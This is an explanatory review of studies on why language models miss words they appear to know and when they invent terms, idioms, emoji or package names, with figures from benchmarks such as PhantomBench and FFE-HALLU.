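The test has 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words, mostly nouns. In a pilot, models named about 90% of the words that appear in a large collection of film subtitles, so the researchers chose rarer words for two-thirds of the English set. They left out proper names and definitions that give away part of the answer.

Six open-weight models from 2024 took the test, four sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3.1. The prompt demanded a single word, which left no room for abstention. Each model made one greedy attempt and 20 sampled ones, and failed on a word only if none of the 21 answers was acceptable. Even this doesn't prove that the word can never appear. If a model has a 10% chance of producing it in each sample, the chance that 20 samples all miss it is

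0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The models failed on 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones. The researchers made the Chinese set harder, so the difference is a poor measure of the models' relative ability in the two languages.

The next test was multiple-choice. The wrong options were a word with similar spelling, a word with an overlapping definition and a random word of similar frequency. The models saw each set of options in four orders, and a word counted as recognised if they chose it in at least three. Recognised words outnumbered clearly unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

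A model can pass such a test by elimination, without having learned the word. To see how often this might happen, the researchers replaced the right answer with a real word that fitted the definition only loosely. Four of the models chose the substitute for 28–41% of the items. When the right word was an option, they chose it 48–61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the substitute. The test was easier for rarer words such as *dittany* and *muntjac*, because the wrong options came from more distant subjects.

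Qwen2.5-72B judged definitions written by four of the models. The models correctly defined 73–81% of the English words they had recognised but couldn't name, compared with about 92% of the words they could name. So a model can often define a word that it never produces when given a description of its meaning.

In the strictest count, a word had to pass both the definition test and a harder multiple-choice test in which every wrong option resembled the definition. Words that passed both made up about 63% of the failures in English (a ratio of 1.70 to 1 over all other words) and about 39% in Chinese (0.65 to 1). The Chinese figure may be too low, because the judge accepted only 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's definitions of Chinese words that the model could name.

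### Adding the first letter

In the main experiment, the researchers took the words that a model had missed 21 times and asked for them again, giving the model the first letter of each English word or the first character of each Chinese word, but no answer options.

Qwen2.5-72B answered *isolationism* every time it was given the definition of *unilateralism*. When told that the word began with *u*, it produced *unilateralism* in all 20 samples. It never produced the word without the letter or with a wrong one. Llama-3.1-70B answered *lightsout* when the word was *taps*, the American military's bugle call for lights out, but produced *taps* in all 20 samples when told that the word began with *t*.

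Most cases were less clear. Some words were missing only by chance and would have appeared with more attempts, so the researchers compared the letter with a matched retry, which repeats the original question for another 20 samples.

| Question | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated unchanged | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| With the correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
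| With a wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

A word counts as produced if it appears in any sample. Giving the correct letter, or the correct character in Chinese, helped every model in both languages. The Chinese character led models to produce fewer words than the English letter did, even though it is a bigger hint.

A wrong letter did harm, but much less than the right one did good. If a user's guess at the first letter is right with probability *p*, the English figures give a success rate of 0.616*p* + 0.048(1 − *p*). That beats the unchanged question whenever *p* is above about 0.11, so a half-remembered letter is usually worth mentioning. (A user who sees one reply rather than 20 would have a lower success rate in every row, and the break-even point could shift.)

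The letter also helped with words that the models had failed to recognise. In English, models given the letter produced 49% of these words, compared with 63% of the words they had recognised. Failing the multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a word.

### Memory or search?

A model may link the missing word to the definition too weakly to produce it unaided, and the letter may strengthen that link. Or the model may use the letter to search its whole vocabulary for a word that fits. Xia and colleagues ran several controls but could not fully separate these explanations.

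In one control, the letter belonged to a pseudoword, a made-up string that looks like a word. The models produced that pseudoword in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. This shows they don't assemble just any string that starts with the right letter. But the prompt asked for a real word, and a model would be unlikely to hit on one particular made-up string. The result doesn't show how often the models invented other words.

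In another control, the models were given the letter of a decoy, a real word that didn't answer the definition. In English, they produced the decoy for 14–21% of the items, and they produced the right word for 53–73% of the same items when given its letter instead. A search would also favour the right word, though, because it fits the definition better. The researchers therefore looked at decoys that fitted about as well as the right word. In English, the models still produced the right word more often (62% against 33%), but this result rests on only 44 words, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, the figures were 32% and 31%.

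If the first letter helped only by narrowing a search, it should help more when fewer words begin with it. The letter brought out the right word for 65% of the English words with the least common first letters and 56% of those with the most common. The difference fits this explanation, but it is small enough to be chance.

Another possibility is that the model builds the right word from its parts. A model that has learned *unilateral* and *-ism* could construct *unilateralism* from the definition and the letter *u*, without having learned the whole word. Restricting the letter test to words like *muntjac*, whose parts don't reveal their meaning, would help rule this out.

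The letter helped about as much when a definition was ambiguous as when it fitted only one word, so its effect can't be explained by it telling the model which of several good answers the researchers wanted. Three annotators checked the definitions of the English words that models had failed on, and a majority agreed that only one word fitted for 330 of 640. The language model that screened the items had accepted more of them. The letter added 50.5 points for those 330 definitions and 50.1 for the other 310.

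Some of the "wrong" words were acceptable because the items were ambiguous. Llama-3.1-70B wrote new lists of acceptable answers for a sample of 299 English items, and these lists included the tested model's most common answer for 9–28% of the items it had failed, depending on the model.

### Asking the model and measuring it

A person in a tip-of-the-tongue state can usually say so. To test whether models can too, the researchers let them reply with the word, "TOT" if they knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, or "DK" if they didn't know it. Qwen2.5-72B answered *isolationism* again. When the researchers told it this was wrong, it answered "DK", although it could pick *unilateralism* from a list.

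Rejecting the wrong answer first matters because otherwise the model's response may describe a different word. One model could name *adventure* from its definition, but when given the definition in a new conversation and asked for the word's first letter, it gave *E*, apparently because the definition suggested *escapade*.

If the reports were informative, models would output "TOT" (tip of the tongue) more often for words they could recognise than for words they couldn't. After a rejected answer, the odds ratio between the two was 1.06 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.50), where 1 means no difference. How often a model output "TOT" depended mostly on its developer. In new conversations, Gemma-3-27B did so for 4 of the 1,503 English words and Mistral-7B for 1,468.

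Xia and colleagues then compared four signals computed from the models with a rating that the models stated themselves:

- **Candidate entropy** measures how much 20 sampled answers vary. If answer *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the samples, the entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. It is 0 when all the answers agree, and 1.5 when one word takes half the samples and two others a quarter each.
- **P(True)** is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct, computed after it has answered.
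- **A hidden-state probe** is a simple classifier that predicts failure from the numbers inside the model before it answers.
- **The probability of "Yes"** comes from asking, before any attempt, whether the model would recognise the word among four options. The researchers read the probability of the token *Yes* and ignore what the model would actually reply.
- **The stated rating** comes from asking how confident the model is of picking the word out of four, on a scale from 0 to 100.

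They scored each signal by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Suppose two failures have entropies of 1.5 and 0.4, and two successes have 0.2 and 0.9. The failure has the higher entropy in three of the four failure-success pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

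| Signal | What it requires | AUC for failed naming |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | An answer and a second pass | 0.72–0.84 |
| Candidate entropy | 20 answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Hidden-state probe | One pass, with access to the model's internals | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "Yes" | One pass, with access to token probabilities | 0.52–0.70 |
| Stated rating | One reply | 0.50–0.59 |

The stated rating predicted poorly partly because it concerns recognising the word. These models recognised most of the words they couldn't name, so a high rating for a word they failed to produce may be right. But the rating was no better at predicting which of those words the model would recognise, with an AUC of 0.48–0.56. The probability of "Yes" came from nearly the same question and did somewhat better, which suggests that some information is lost when the model states its confidence as a number. The ratings also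 took only 3 to 19 different values, even when the prompt asked the model to use the whole scale.

The computed signals may mostly reflect how hard a word is for models in general. The other five models' failure rate on a word was a better predictor of a model's failure than any of the signals, with an AUC of 0.86–0.93. None of the signals reliably separated recognised from unrecognised words. A chatbot that used them could warn users that its answer was probably wrong, but it could not reliably tell them whether it had the right word.

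### The first token of a factual answer

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with trivia questions in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which shares its title with Xu and colleagues' reverse dictionary study. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. For example, a model asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might be given *P* and have to complete *Paris*.

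The test covered 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and included only answers of at least two tokens, so that the hint, the answer's first token, was never the whole answer. The hint corrected 22–49% of the errors, and over 40% for all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected about the same proportion of them. Llama-3.1 8B made 4,628 errors, of which the hint corrected 46.3%, while the 70B version made 3,058, of which it corrected 46.7%.

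These tokens average three to four characters, so they reveal more than a single letter. The hint still helped when the token was a single character, though less. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, and a plausible but wrong token also lowered it in checks on two Llama models.

The letter test had given a very different result for facts. When Xia and colleagues tried it on capitals, chemical elements and two-digit multiplications, models produced only 2% of the answers they had previously failed to give but could recognise. Of the 300 questions, 90 were multiplications, and each model had failed on about 100 questions overall. If most of those failures were multiplications, the two results don't contradict each other, because knowing the first digit of a product does little to help a model calculate the rest.

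The hint worked best when the model had already ranked the right token near the top. It corrected about two-thirds of errors where that token had ranked second to fifth, but less than a third where at least a thousand tokens had ranked above it. Access to an answer therefore seems to be a matter of degree.

Sok and colleagues tested whether the hint did more than narrow the options by pairing questions with the same type of answer. They tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's answer, such as *P* for Paris and *L* for London, choosing tokens the model had found similarly probable. If the hint only narrowed the options, the model should continue both with equal confidence. The four models in this test were more confident after the correct token for 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

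This preference isn't strong enough for a model to find the answer unaided. The researchers had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters for each question and keep the answer it was most confident in. For two-thirds of the questions, one of the attempts was right, but the model was usually more confident in the answer that began with its original, wrong character. In a reverse query, a chatbot could instead show all 36 answers to a user who would recognise the word.

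### How a right answer gets outscored

*On the Tip of the Tongue* is also the title of a paper by Ruscio and Thompson (2026), who examine what happens inside a model when a wrong first token wins. A model processes a question in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, the model's internal state. At the end, the model gives each token *v* a score by multiplying the final state *h* with that token's own list of numbers, *W*ᵥ:

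*z*ᵥ = *h* · *W*ᵥ

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. If *a* is the first token of the right answer and *b* is its strongest competitor, the selection margin is

*M* = *z*ₐ − *z*_b

A negative margin means that the right token scores lower than its competitor. Suppose the final state is (3, 1). The right token is *un*, which starts *unilateralism*, with the list (3, 4), and the competitor is *isol*, which starts *isolationism*, with (5, 0). (Real lists have thousands of numbers.) Then *un* scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 13 and *isol* scores 3 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 15. The margin is −2, so the model starts writing *isolationism*, even though *un* scored almost as high.

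Ruscio and Thompson asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 factual questions. When a model's first token was wrong, they looked for the right one in the middle layers, before the model had finished computing. They called the right answer readable if its first token scored higher in those layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. Using three methods of reading the layers, they found the right answer readable in 23–43% of failures. A control method trained on random labels flagged 10–15% of failures, so part of the 23–43% is chance. All three methods agreed that the right answer was readable in only 10–16% of failures.

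The researchers then changed the final state so that the right token had as much support as right answers typically have when the model succeeds. In the example, this could move the state from (3, 1) to (4.2, 2.6), in the direction of *un*. The table includes a second possible competitor, with numbers closer to those of *un*.

| Token | Its numbers | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
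| *un* | (3, 4) | 13 | 23 |
| *isol* | (5, 0) | 15 | 21 |
| A more similar competitor | (4, 3) | 15 | 24.6 |

The change raises the right token *un*'s margin over *isol* from −2 to +2, so *un* now scores higher. The more similar competitor gains almost as much as *un* does and still outscores it, leaving *un* with a margin of −1.6.

In the eight models, the change put the right token first in 83–92% of failures, while a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because the researchers had to supply the right token, and pushing the state towards almost any token would raise that token's score. Readable answers were also no easier to restore than unreadable ones. The models completed the right answer in only 31–38% of failures. This figure is more informative because the model has to produce the rest of the answer itself.

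Better evidence comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, such as with "Q:" in place of "Question:". Copying the internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, restored the right first token in 56–89% of cases. Copying a state from a different question did so in at most 12%. For these questions the model had the answer, and the format determined whether it produced that answer. There were only 18 to 45 pairs of successful and failed attempts per model.

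Models also seem to favour common tokens. In 67–82% of failures, the model's average state across all questions already favoured the wrong token, and such preferences tend to follow token frequency in ordinary text. But removing the part of the state linked to frequency restored the right token in at most 5.4% of failures, so frequency isn't the main obstacle. All these figures come from a revised version of the paper. An error in the first version had distorted the final scores, and the authors withdrew a claim that models fall into two types.

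### Traces of the name in small models

Both of these studies concern facts. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit gave three small models an object's description without its name, then looked for the name inside the models. The largest, Phi-3-mini, often failed to name everyday objects, and the smallest, Qwen2-0.5B, named only 30 of 200.

One measure compared the model's state after the description with its states after the right name and ten similar names. In the middle layers, the right name was usually the closest or nearly the closest. Its mean reciprocal rank (1 means always first) peaked between 0.73 and 0.91, depending on the model and the type of description. Chance would give about 0.27.

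Cárdenas Piepereit then took objects that a model couldn't name, but whose description it could pick out when given the name, and matched them with similar objects that it could name. The closeness measure didn't differ significantly between the two groups in any of the models. In a second test, the model's internal states were copied from the description into a prompt without one, to measure how much more probable the name became than when the states came from other descriptions. This increase was about 5 to 12 times smaller for the objects that the models couldn't name. Some information about the name was therefore present when naming failed, but less than when it succeeded.

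This evidence is limited. There were only 15 to 34 matched pairs per model, and copying the states for a whole description comes close to giving the model the description itself. Copying only the state at the last word, halfway through the layers, had almost no effect. A third measure, in which the model puts the copied state into words, stayed near chance. The study also tested whether a description and its paraphrase produce less similar states when naming fails, and the results varied by model.

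### How much is access and how much is ignorance?

Xia and colleagues' models seem to have known, but failed to retrieve, roughly half to two-thirds of the English words they missed 21 times. The lower figure is the additional share of words they found when given the first letter, compared with a matched retry. The upper figure is the share of words that passed both the harder multiple-choice test and the definition test. For Chinese, the same reasoning gives 30–39%. The remainder includes words the model never learned, words it couldn't retrieve from one letter, and acceptable answers that were missing from the key.

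Users seldom ask 21 times, but a model that gives the right word on its tenth attempt does have the word. The six models had missed 35.1% of the English words on average after two attempts and 22.3% after 21, so they produced more than a third of the words they had missed early on just by trying again. If giving them the first letter then lets them produce 61.6% of the rest, the models could produce about three-quarters of the English words they had missed in two attempts. For Chinese, the figure is about 45%. These are generous estimates, because the letter may have helped the models find or build some words that they hadn't linked to the meaning.

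Current models are much stronger than any of these and probably fail on fewer words. A version of the older Qwen2.5-14B trained for reasoning failed on 11.6% of the English words, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary version. When asked to think step by step, the six main models also produced about a third of the English words they had missed 21 times, but only 7% of the Chinese ones.

It is unknown whether failures of access account for the same share of a frontier model's wrong words. Sok and colleagues could correct a similar share of errors in models of different sizes, which suggests that they may. So does Calderon and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 had stored nearly all the facts in their test but couldn't always recall them. However, those facts all came from Wikipedia, and a dialect word or trade jargon may appear in far fewer texts. The models Bui and colleagues tested could produce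 almost none of the Mainz dialect words and had probably never learned most of them.

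## When do models invent a term?

Most naming tests count misnaming and invention together as wrong answers. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) counts them separately for Persian idioms and proverbs. All six models it tested gave some expressions that don't exist in Persian.

### Idioms from their meanings

The researchers took 200 meanings from a Persian online dictionary and asked each model for the matching idiom or proverb. Native speakers then classed each answer as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. A correct answer was a real idiom with the right meaning. An incorrect answer was a real idiom with the wrong meaning, such as "to break a vow" for firmly deciding never to repeat a mistake, which Persian speakers call burning the back of one's hand. A hallucinated answer was an idiom that doesn't exist in Persian. For example, one model answered "a mouse in a haystack"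 for someone who feels superior to others, where the dictionary has "a special thread spun separately".

| Model | Correct | Real but wrong | Hallucinated | Hallucinated when translating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.5% | 19.0% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5% | 24.5% | 27.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 22.5% | 38.0% | 39.5% | 76.0% |
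| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.5% | 40.5% | 42.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.0% | 23.5% | 69.5% | 94.0% |

These rates are upper limits on invention, because the hallucinated class also includes literal phrases, such as the meaning put into plain words, and the paper doesn't count those separately. The prompt also stated that a valid idiom existed and asked for the expression only, so a model that didn't have the idiom had no way to abstain. Every item had a real answer, so the test can't show what happens when there is none. All six models have since been superseded.

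Accuracy alone doesn't predict how a model fails. Hallucinated idioms made up 51–52% of failures for four of the six models, but 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 75% for Qwen3-235B. So two models could have the same accuracy on a naming test while one mostly gives real idioms that don't fit and the other mostly invents idioms.

The last column comes from a second task, in which the models received 200 English idioms and had to give a Persian idiom with the same meaning. Every model hallucinated more often here, and real but wrong idioms became rarer, at 1.5–12% of answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hallucinated answers rose from 15% to 31%, while its real but wrong answers fell from 35% to 9%. A model can translate an English idiom word by word, and the researchers counted such translations as hallucinated because they had asked for an equivalent idiom. The two tasks use different idioms, so the comparison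 is rough, but it suggests that models invent an expression more readily when the question contains words to build it from.

Counting inventions is hard to automate. Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the same answers, using web search to check whether each idiom existed. In the first task, the judges agreed with the native speakers on only 62–76% of answers, depending on the judge and the model being judged. GPT-4.1 often classed non-existent idioms as real ones with the wrong meaning, so a study that relies on such a judge will probably undercount inventions.

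### A word that nobody asked for

Models also invent terms in ordinary prose. *"Actorive"??* (Rips, 2026), a guest post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes a discussion of grammar with a language model, apparently Google's Gemini, which the byline credits as co-author. The model repeatedly used the adjective *actorive*, in phrases such as "direct actorive eventuality recovery", for something to do with the people who carry out an action. Rips could not find the word in the Oxford English Dictionary or through Google.

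When Rips asked whether *actorive* was a real word, the model answered that it wasn't, at least not as an established term, and suggested alternatives including *agentive* and *actor-centered*. So the model had invented a word even though it could suggest suitable established ones.

Google AI instead described *actorive* as "an archaic or reconstructed variant" that turns up in early phonetic research or mistranscribed Latin. This history is fabricated, and it would have reassured a reader who checked the invented word that way. One commenter did find the letters in a Latin quotation on Wiktionary, but another explained that they spell *actori*, a form of *actor*, with the ending *-ue*, meaning "or". As with *dord*, a search hit is weak evidence that a word exists.

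Rips then asked the model whether it had coined a new word. It replied that it had formed *actorive* by analogy with words like *agentive*, *causative* and *stative*. This explanation is also generated text, and the model has no record of its own processing to base it on, so it may be wrong even though it sounds reasonable. A commenter, Jonathan Smith, warned that a model's reflections on its own behaviour are among its least reliable output. Rips agreed, but still thought that some of the factors the model listed had contributed.

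The model had also called *actorive* well formed, which is debatable. Another reader, Gokul Madhavan, felt *-ive* belongs on strongly verbal stems and would have expected *actorial*.

Even when a model presents a word as new, it can fabricate evidence for it. One reader of the post had once asked ChatGPT for neologisms, and it gave a false etymology of *smile* to justify one of them.

### How the pieces lead to a new word

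The way models generate text is enough to explain how a word like *actorive* can beat a real one. A model commits to the first piece of a word before it has chosen the rest. Suppose that a discussion has mentioned actors many times, and that the model reaches a point where it needs an adjective. (The splits and probabilities are invented.)

| First piece | Next piece | Whole word |
|---|---|---|
| *agent*: 0.45 | *ive*: 0.9 | *agentive*: 0.405 |
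| *actor*: 0.55 | *ive*: 0.5 | *actorive*: 0.275 |
| *actor*: 0.55 | *-centered*: 0.3 | *actor-centered*: 0.165 |

*Agentive* is the most probable whole word, but greedy decoding starts with *actor*, continues with *ive* and produces *actorive*. Sampling would produce *actorive* more than a quarter of the time. Once the word is in the context, the model is more likely to write it again, which may be why Rips saw it repeatedly.

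The pieces don't even have to mean anything. A model may receive *northeastern* as *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, an example from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues propose in that paper that models have an implicit vocabulary, which turns familiar sequences of tokens into something like a single word in the early layers. If they are right, an invented word might lack an entry there, and a model could sometimes detect this when it processes what it has written. But a rare real word might lack an entry too, so the signal would be ambiguous.

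A model that assembles words this way can also produce real words it has never learned, as in the experiment with recent Korean coinages. A reader can't tell from the answer's form whether the word already existed or the model invented it.

### The seahorse emoji

Emoji come from a closed list set by Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, and that list has never included a seahorse. Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026) reports that Unicode declined the last serious proposal for one in 2018. Many people remember a seahorse emoji anyway, but the only one found so far is on a Toshiba word processor from 1988, where it stood in for the dragon of the zodiac.

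In 2025, users found that several chatbots confidently answered that there is a seahorse emoji, although none exists. When asked to show it, the chatbots printed a fish, a horse or a shell, and sometimes produced a series of failed corrections.

In 2025, Theia Vogel, who blogs about AI research, explained why models asked for a seahorse emoji produce a different one. Vogel used the logit lens, a method for seeing which tokens a model would output if it stopped at an earlier layer. According to *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026), Vogel found that the late layers combine "seahorse" and "emoji" into one representation. For an animal that has an emoji, this leads to the right symbol. In the last step, the model scores all of its tokens against that representation, as Brian Huang also says in an explanation quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*. Since no token stands for a seahorse emoji,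 one for a similar symbol gets the highest score. A reverse dictionary without *aglet* on its list returns *shoelace* for the same reason.

The wrong symbol then becomes part of the text. A fish after the words "here is the seahorse emoji" is an obvious mistake, so the model will probably correct itself and try again, failing in the same way.

The model starts from a false belief that the seahorse emoji exists. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes two explanations that Vogel considered. Models may have picked up the belief from people who misremember, or they may have inferred it from the many other sea creatures in Unicode. Spicker argues that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its output fails, but without the false belief, nothing would lead a model to state that the emoji exists and then try to output it.

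A request for a word that doesn't exist can start from the same kind of false belief but end differently. A model isn't limited to a fixed list of words, so it can combine word pieces into a new word instead of producing a similar existing one. The invented word also doesn't look wrong in context. "The plastic tip of a shoelace is called a *cordicule*" reads well, so nothing in the text prompts a correction. This is an inference from how generation works, and nobody seems to have compared the two cases directly.

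The closed list of emoji limits which symbols a model can produce, but not what it writes about them. *Seahorse*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, collects eight replies to the request "Show me a seahorse emoji". Three were correct. One showed a dolphin and gave its code as U+1F98C, which is the deer. Another offered to paste U+1F9A4, the dodo. The longest went through dozens of animals and falsely dated the seahorse emoji to Unicode 13.0, in 2020. A single reply can therefore contain both a real emoji similar to the one requested and an invented history.

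Heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly, while GPT-5 and Claude struggled. Later models seem to do better. Opper, a company that puts one question to several models at once, has run several polls on whether a seahorse emoji exists. In one, all six models voted yes, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 reversed itself mid-reply. In others, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 voted yes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast voted no. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro all correctly voted no.

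That is one reply per model, and all of these models now have successors. The improvement may also be specific to the seahorse emoji. Sonar Pro cited web pages about the missing emoji, and Gemini's reply to heise online mentioned that AI models hallucinate it. A model with access to text about this mistake can avoid it without getting any better at detecting other symbols or words that don't exist. A fairer test would use a missing emoji that nobody has written about.

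### Software packages

Programmers rely on packages, ready-made code that other people publish under a name in a public registry. A model can produce a package name that doesn't exist, but anyone can check the name against the registry, so inventions are easy to count. Asking for code is also a little like making a reverse query, because the user describes what a program should do and the model has to name a package that does it.

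Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that, on average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The research is from 2024, so these rates are probably outdated.

The team took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. 43% of the invented names appeared every time. Checking whether repeated samples agree is therefore a poor way to catch these inventions, as it was with *isolationism*.

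This makes a new kind of attack possible. An attacker can ask a model for code, note which package it invents, and publish malicious code under that name, according to the team's summary for USENIX, a computing association. A programmer who checks the registry will then find the package. Invented words that people copy onto websites pose a similar problem for lexicographers, though without an attacker.

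Spracklen's explanation for invented package names would apply to words too. Code has a structure that a model must follow, which makes it easier for models to "pin themselves in a corner", as Spracklen put it in Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*. A model that has begun a line with an instruction to load a package has to continue with a name, much as a model that has written "The word for this is" has to continue with a word.

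Someone who uses an invented word in a letter may never find out that the word isn't real, whereas a programmer gets an error message when a package doesn't exist.

### Technical terms in French

Translators of scientific texts have to find the term that specialists in the other language use. Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026), in *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, tested whether models could do this. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek 160 English terms from the Earth sciences and language technology, each in a sentence, and asked for the French equivalents. This task resembles a reverse query because the model has to produce a name that a field has settled on, but here the model gets an English term as well as a context.

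The prompt defined the main equivalent as a term that appears in terminology databases or is frequent in similar texts, so every answer given as a main equivalent implied that French specialists use the term. A professional translator checked the answers against databases and collections of specialised texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best and GPT-4o worst.

The researchers don't report how many of the wrong terms were inventions, but their examples show how the errors arise.

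| English term | A model's answer | Established French term |
|---|---|---|
| megathrust earthquake | *séisme de mégaséquence* | *séisme de méga-chevauchement* |
| inductively coupled plasma mass spectrometry | *spectrométrie de masse à plasma induit* | *spectrométrie de masse à plasma à couplage inductif* |
| volatile cycling | *recyclage des éléments volatils* | *cycle des éléments volatils* |

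*Recyclage* means recycling, so the last answer is a real expression with the wrong meaning. The others are harder to classify because each word is real French and only the combination is wrong. Misnaming is therefore harder to distinguish from invention with multi-word terms than with *ferrule* and *cordicule*, and a checker has to look up the whole phrase.

Some of these near misses would still help an expert. A translator who searches a collection of French texts for *spectrométrie de masse* near *plasma* will soon find the established term. Minder and colleagues caution that this takes experience, and a student might simply copy the answer.

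All four models also rated their confidence, and each gave somewhat lower ratings on average when it had missed the main equivalent. The drop was clearest for Claude Sonnet 4.5. High ratings for wrong terms were still common, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gave high confidence ratings whether they were right or not.

The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a scientific source for each French term and quote a sentence from it that contained the term. They told it not to invent sources or quotations. Most of the sources did not exist, at least not in French, and the researchers could not find any of the quoted sentences. The model's scores also fell in both fields, but Minder and colleagues note that results vary between runs, so the instructions may not have caused the drop. Asking a model to prove that a term is in use can therefore produce a second fabrication that supports the first,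 and a reader has to check the reference to discover it.

### Could a model check its own word?

After writing *actorive*, the model could still tell Rips that it wasn't an established word. Hosseini and colleagues tested this ability with 200 fake Persian idioms. They made some by changing one word of a real idiom, so that "The moon won't stay behind the clouds" became "The sun won't stay behind the clouds". For each fake idiom, they asked separately whether it was real and whether it was fake.

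Averaged over the two questions, GPT-4.1 accepted 14.5% of the fakes as real, Qwen3-235B 21%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62% and Gemma3-27B 83%. Yet Qwen3-235B had hallucinated the most when asked for an idiom, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the least. So a model that invents many expressions may still be fairly good at rejecting fake ones, and a second question could catch some of its inventions. The wording matters, however, since DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% of the fakes under one question and 3.5% under the other.

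This test contains no real idioms, so a model that rejected every expression would get a perfect score, yet it would be useless to anyone who had found a rare but genuine idiom. The test can't measure how often models reject real idioms, and no published study seems to measure that error for the words that models reject.

Spicker describes anecdotal reports from a Reddit thread, where users said that some models had denied, often confidently, that *ununderstandable* is a word and that other models had defined it wrongly. Spicker couldn't verify all of the reports. The word follows a regular English pattern, but Spicker found it in no mainstream dictionary or standard reference corpus. A model could therefore fairly reply that it isn't in the dictionary, but saying that it isn't a word goes too far, because many real words never get into a general dictionary.

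### Meanings without a word

No published test seems to give models a set of meanings, some of which have no word, ask "Is there a word for this?" and count the invented answers. The Persian meanings all had an idiom, and the English terms all had a French equivalent. *PhantomBench* (2026) starts from made-up terms, such as *entermolecule* (from *enteric* and *macromolecule*), rather than from meanings.

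Research on translation comes closer, since there is a gap to translate whenever the other language lacks a word. Jung and colleagues cite an experiment in which systems translated sentences with family terms such as *brother* into Russian, Korean, Japanese, Hungarian and Mongolian. The translations strayed further from the original meaning than those of sentences without gaps. A system that has to choose between a word for an older brother and one for a younger brother can easily add information that wasn't in the original. This error is a form of misnaming, and the experiment didn't count invented words.

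Two newer projects also address the question indirectly. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) tests whether open-weight models use culturally specific kinship terms in messages when the prompt states the relationship, but it covers only terms that exist. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026) collects sentences whose meaning no single translation fully captures, with English translations that compensate in different ways. Its early evidence on which of these strategies people prefer in which case could help in judging a descriptive phrase or a borrowed word as an answer to a reverse query.

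Models could invent terms more or less often for lexical gaps than for Persian idioms. They could do so more often because no established word competes with the invented one, and because "What is the word for X?" assumes that there is one. They could do so less often because an ordinary conversation lets a model say that it knows of no such word, which the prompt for the Persian idioms did not. A model can also repeat what it has read about a well-known gap, such as English having no word for *consuegros*, but it can't do this for a feeling that no one has written about.

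## Do reverse queries produce more confident fabrication than definition queries?

The question is still open, because no published study seems to have compared fabrication rates in both directions on comparable items. Researchers have asked models to define terms that don't exist, but in reverse queries they have asked for words that do exist. The definition tests come closer to measuring fabrication, because a made-up term has no correct definition for a model to give.

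### Asking about terms that don't exist

*PhantomBench*, released in June 2026 and since revised, is the largest forward test. It contains 62,411 nonexistent items: 36,901 terms, about four-fifths of them medical, and 25,510 names of events, places, books and the like.

To invent a term, the researchers replaced half the words of a real one with words from other terms or with blended words, turning *nuclear chemistry* into *entermolecule chemistry*, for example. To invent a name, they attached a rarer phrase to a common pattern, as in *Battle for Wagner*. They then searched for every candidate in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded any that appeared there, which was more than a quarter of them (31,001 of 109,573).

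A term can exist without appearing in Dolma, so the researchers ran two more checks on a sample of 2,260 items. A model with web search judged that 4.6% of the items existed, and 6.9% appeared in Dolma in a slightly different form. Leaving out either group changed the results by less than two percentage points.

The researchers asked each model several kinds of question and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether each reply abstained. Abstaining included expressing enough doubt, asking for context and suggesting that the user meant another term. All other replies counted as hallucinations. On a sample of 120 replies, the judge agreed with four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

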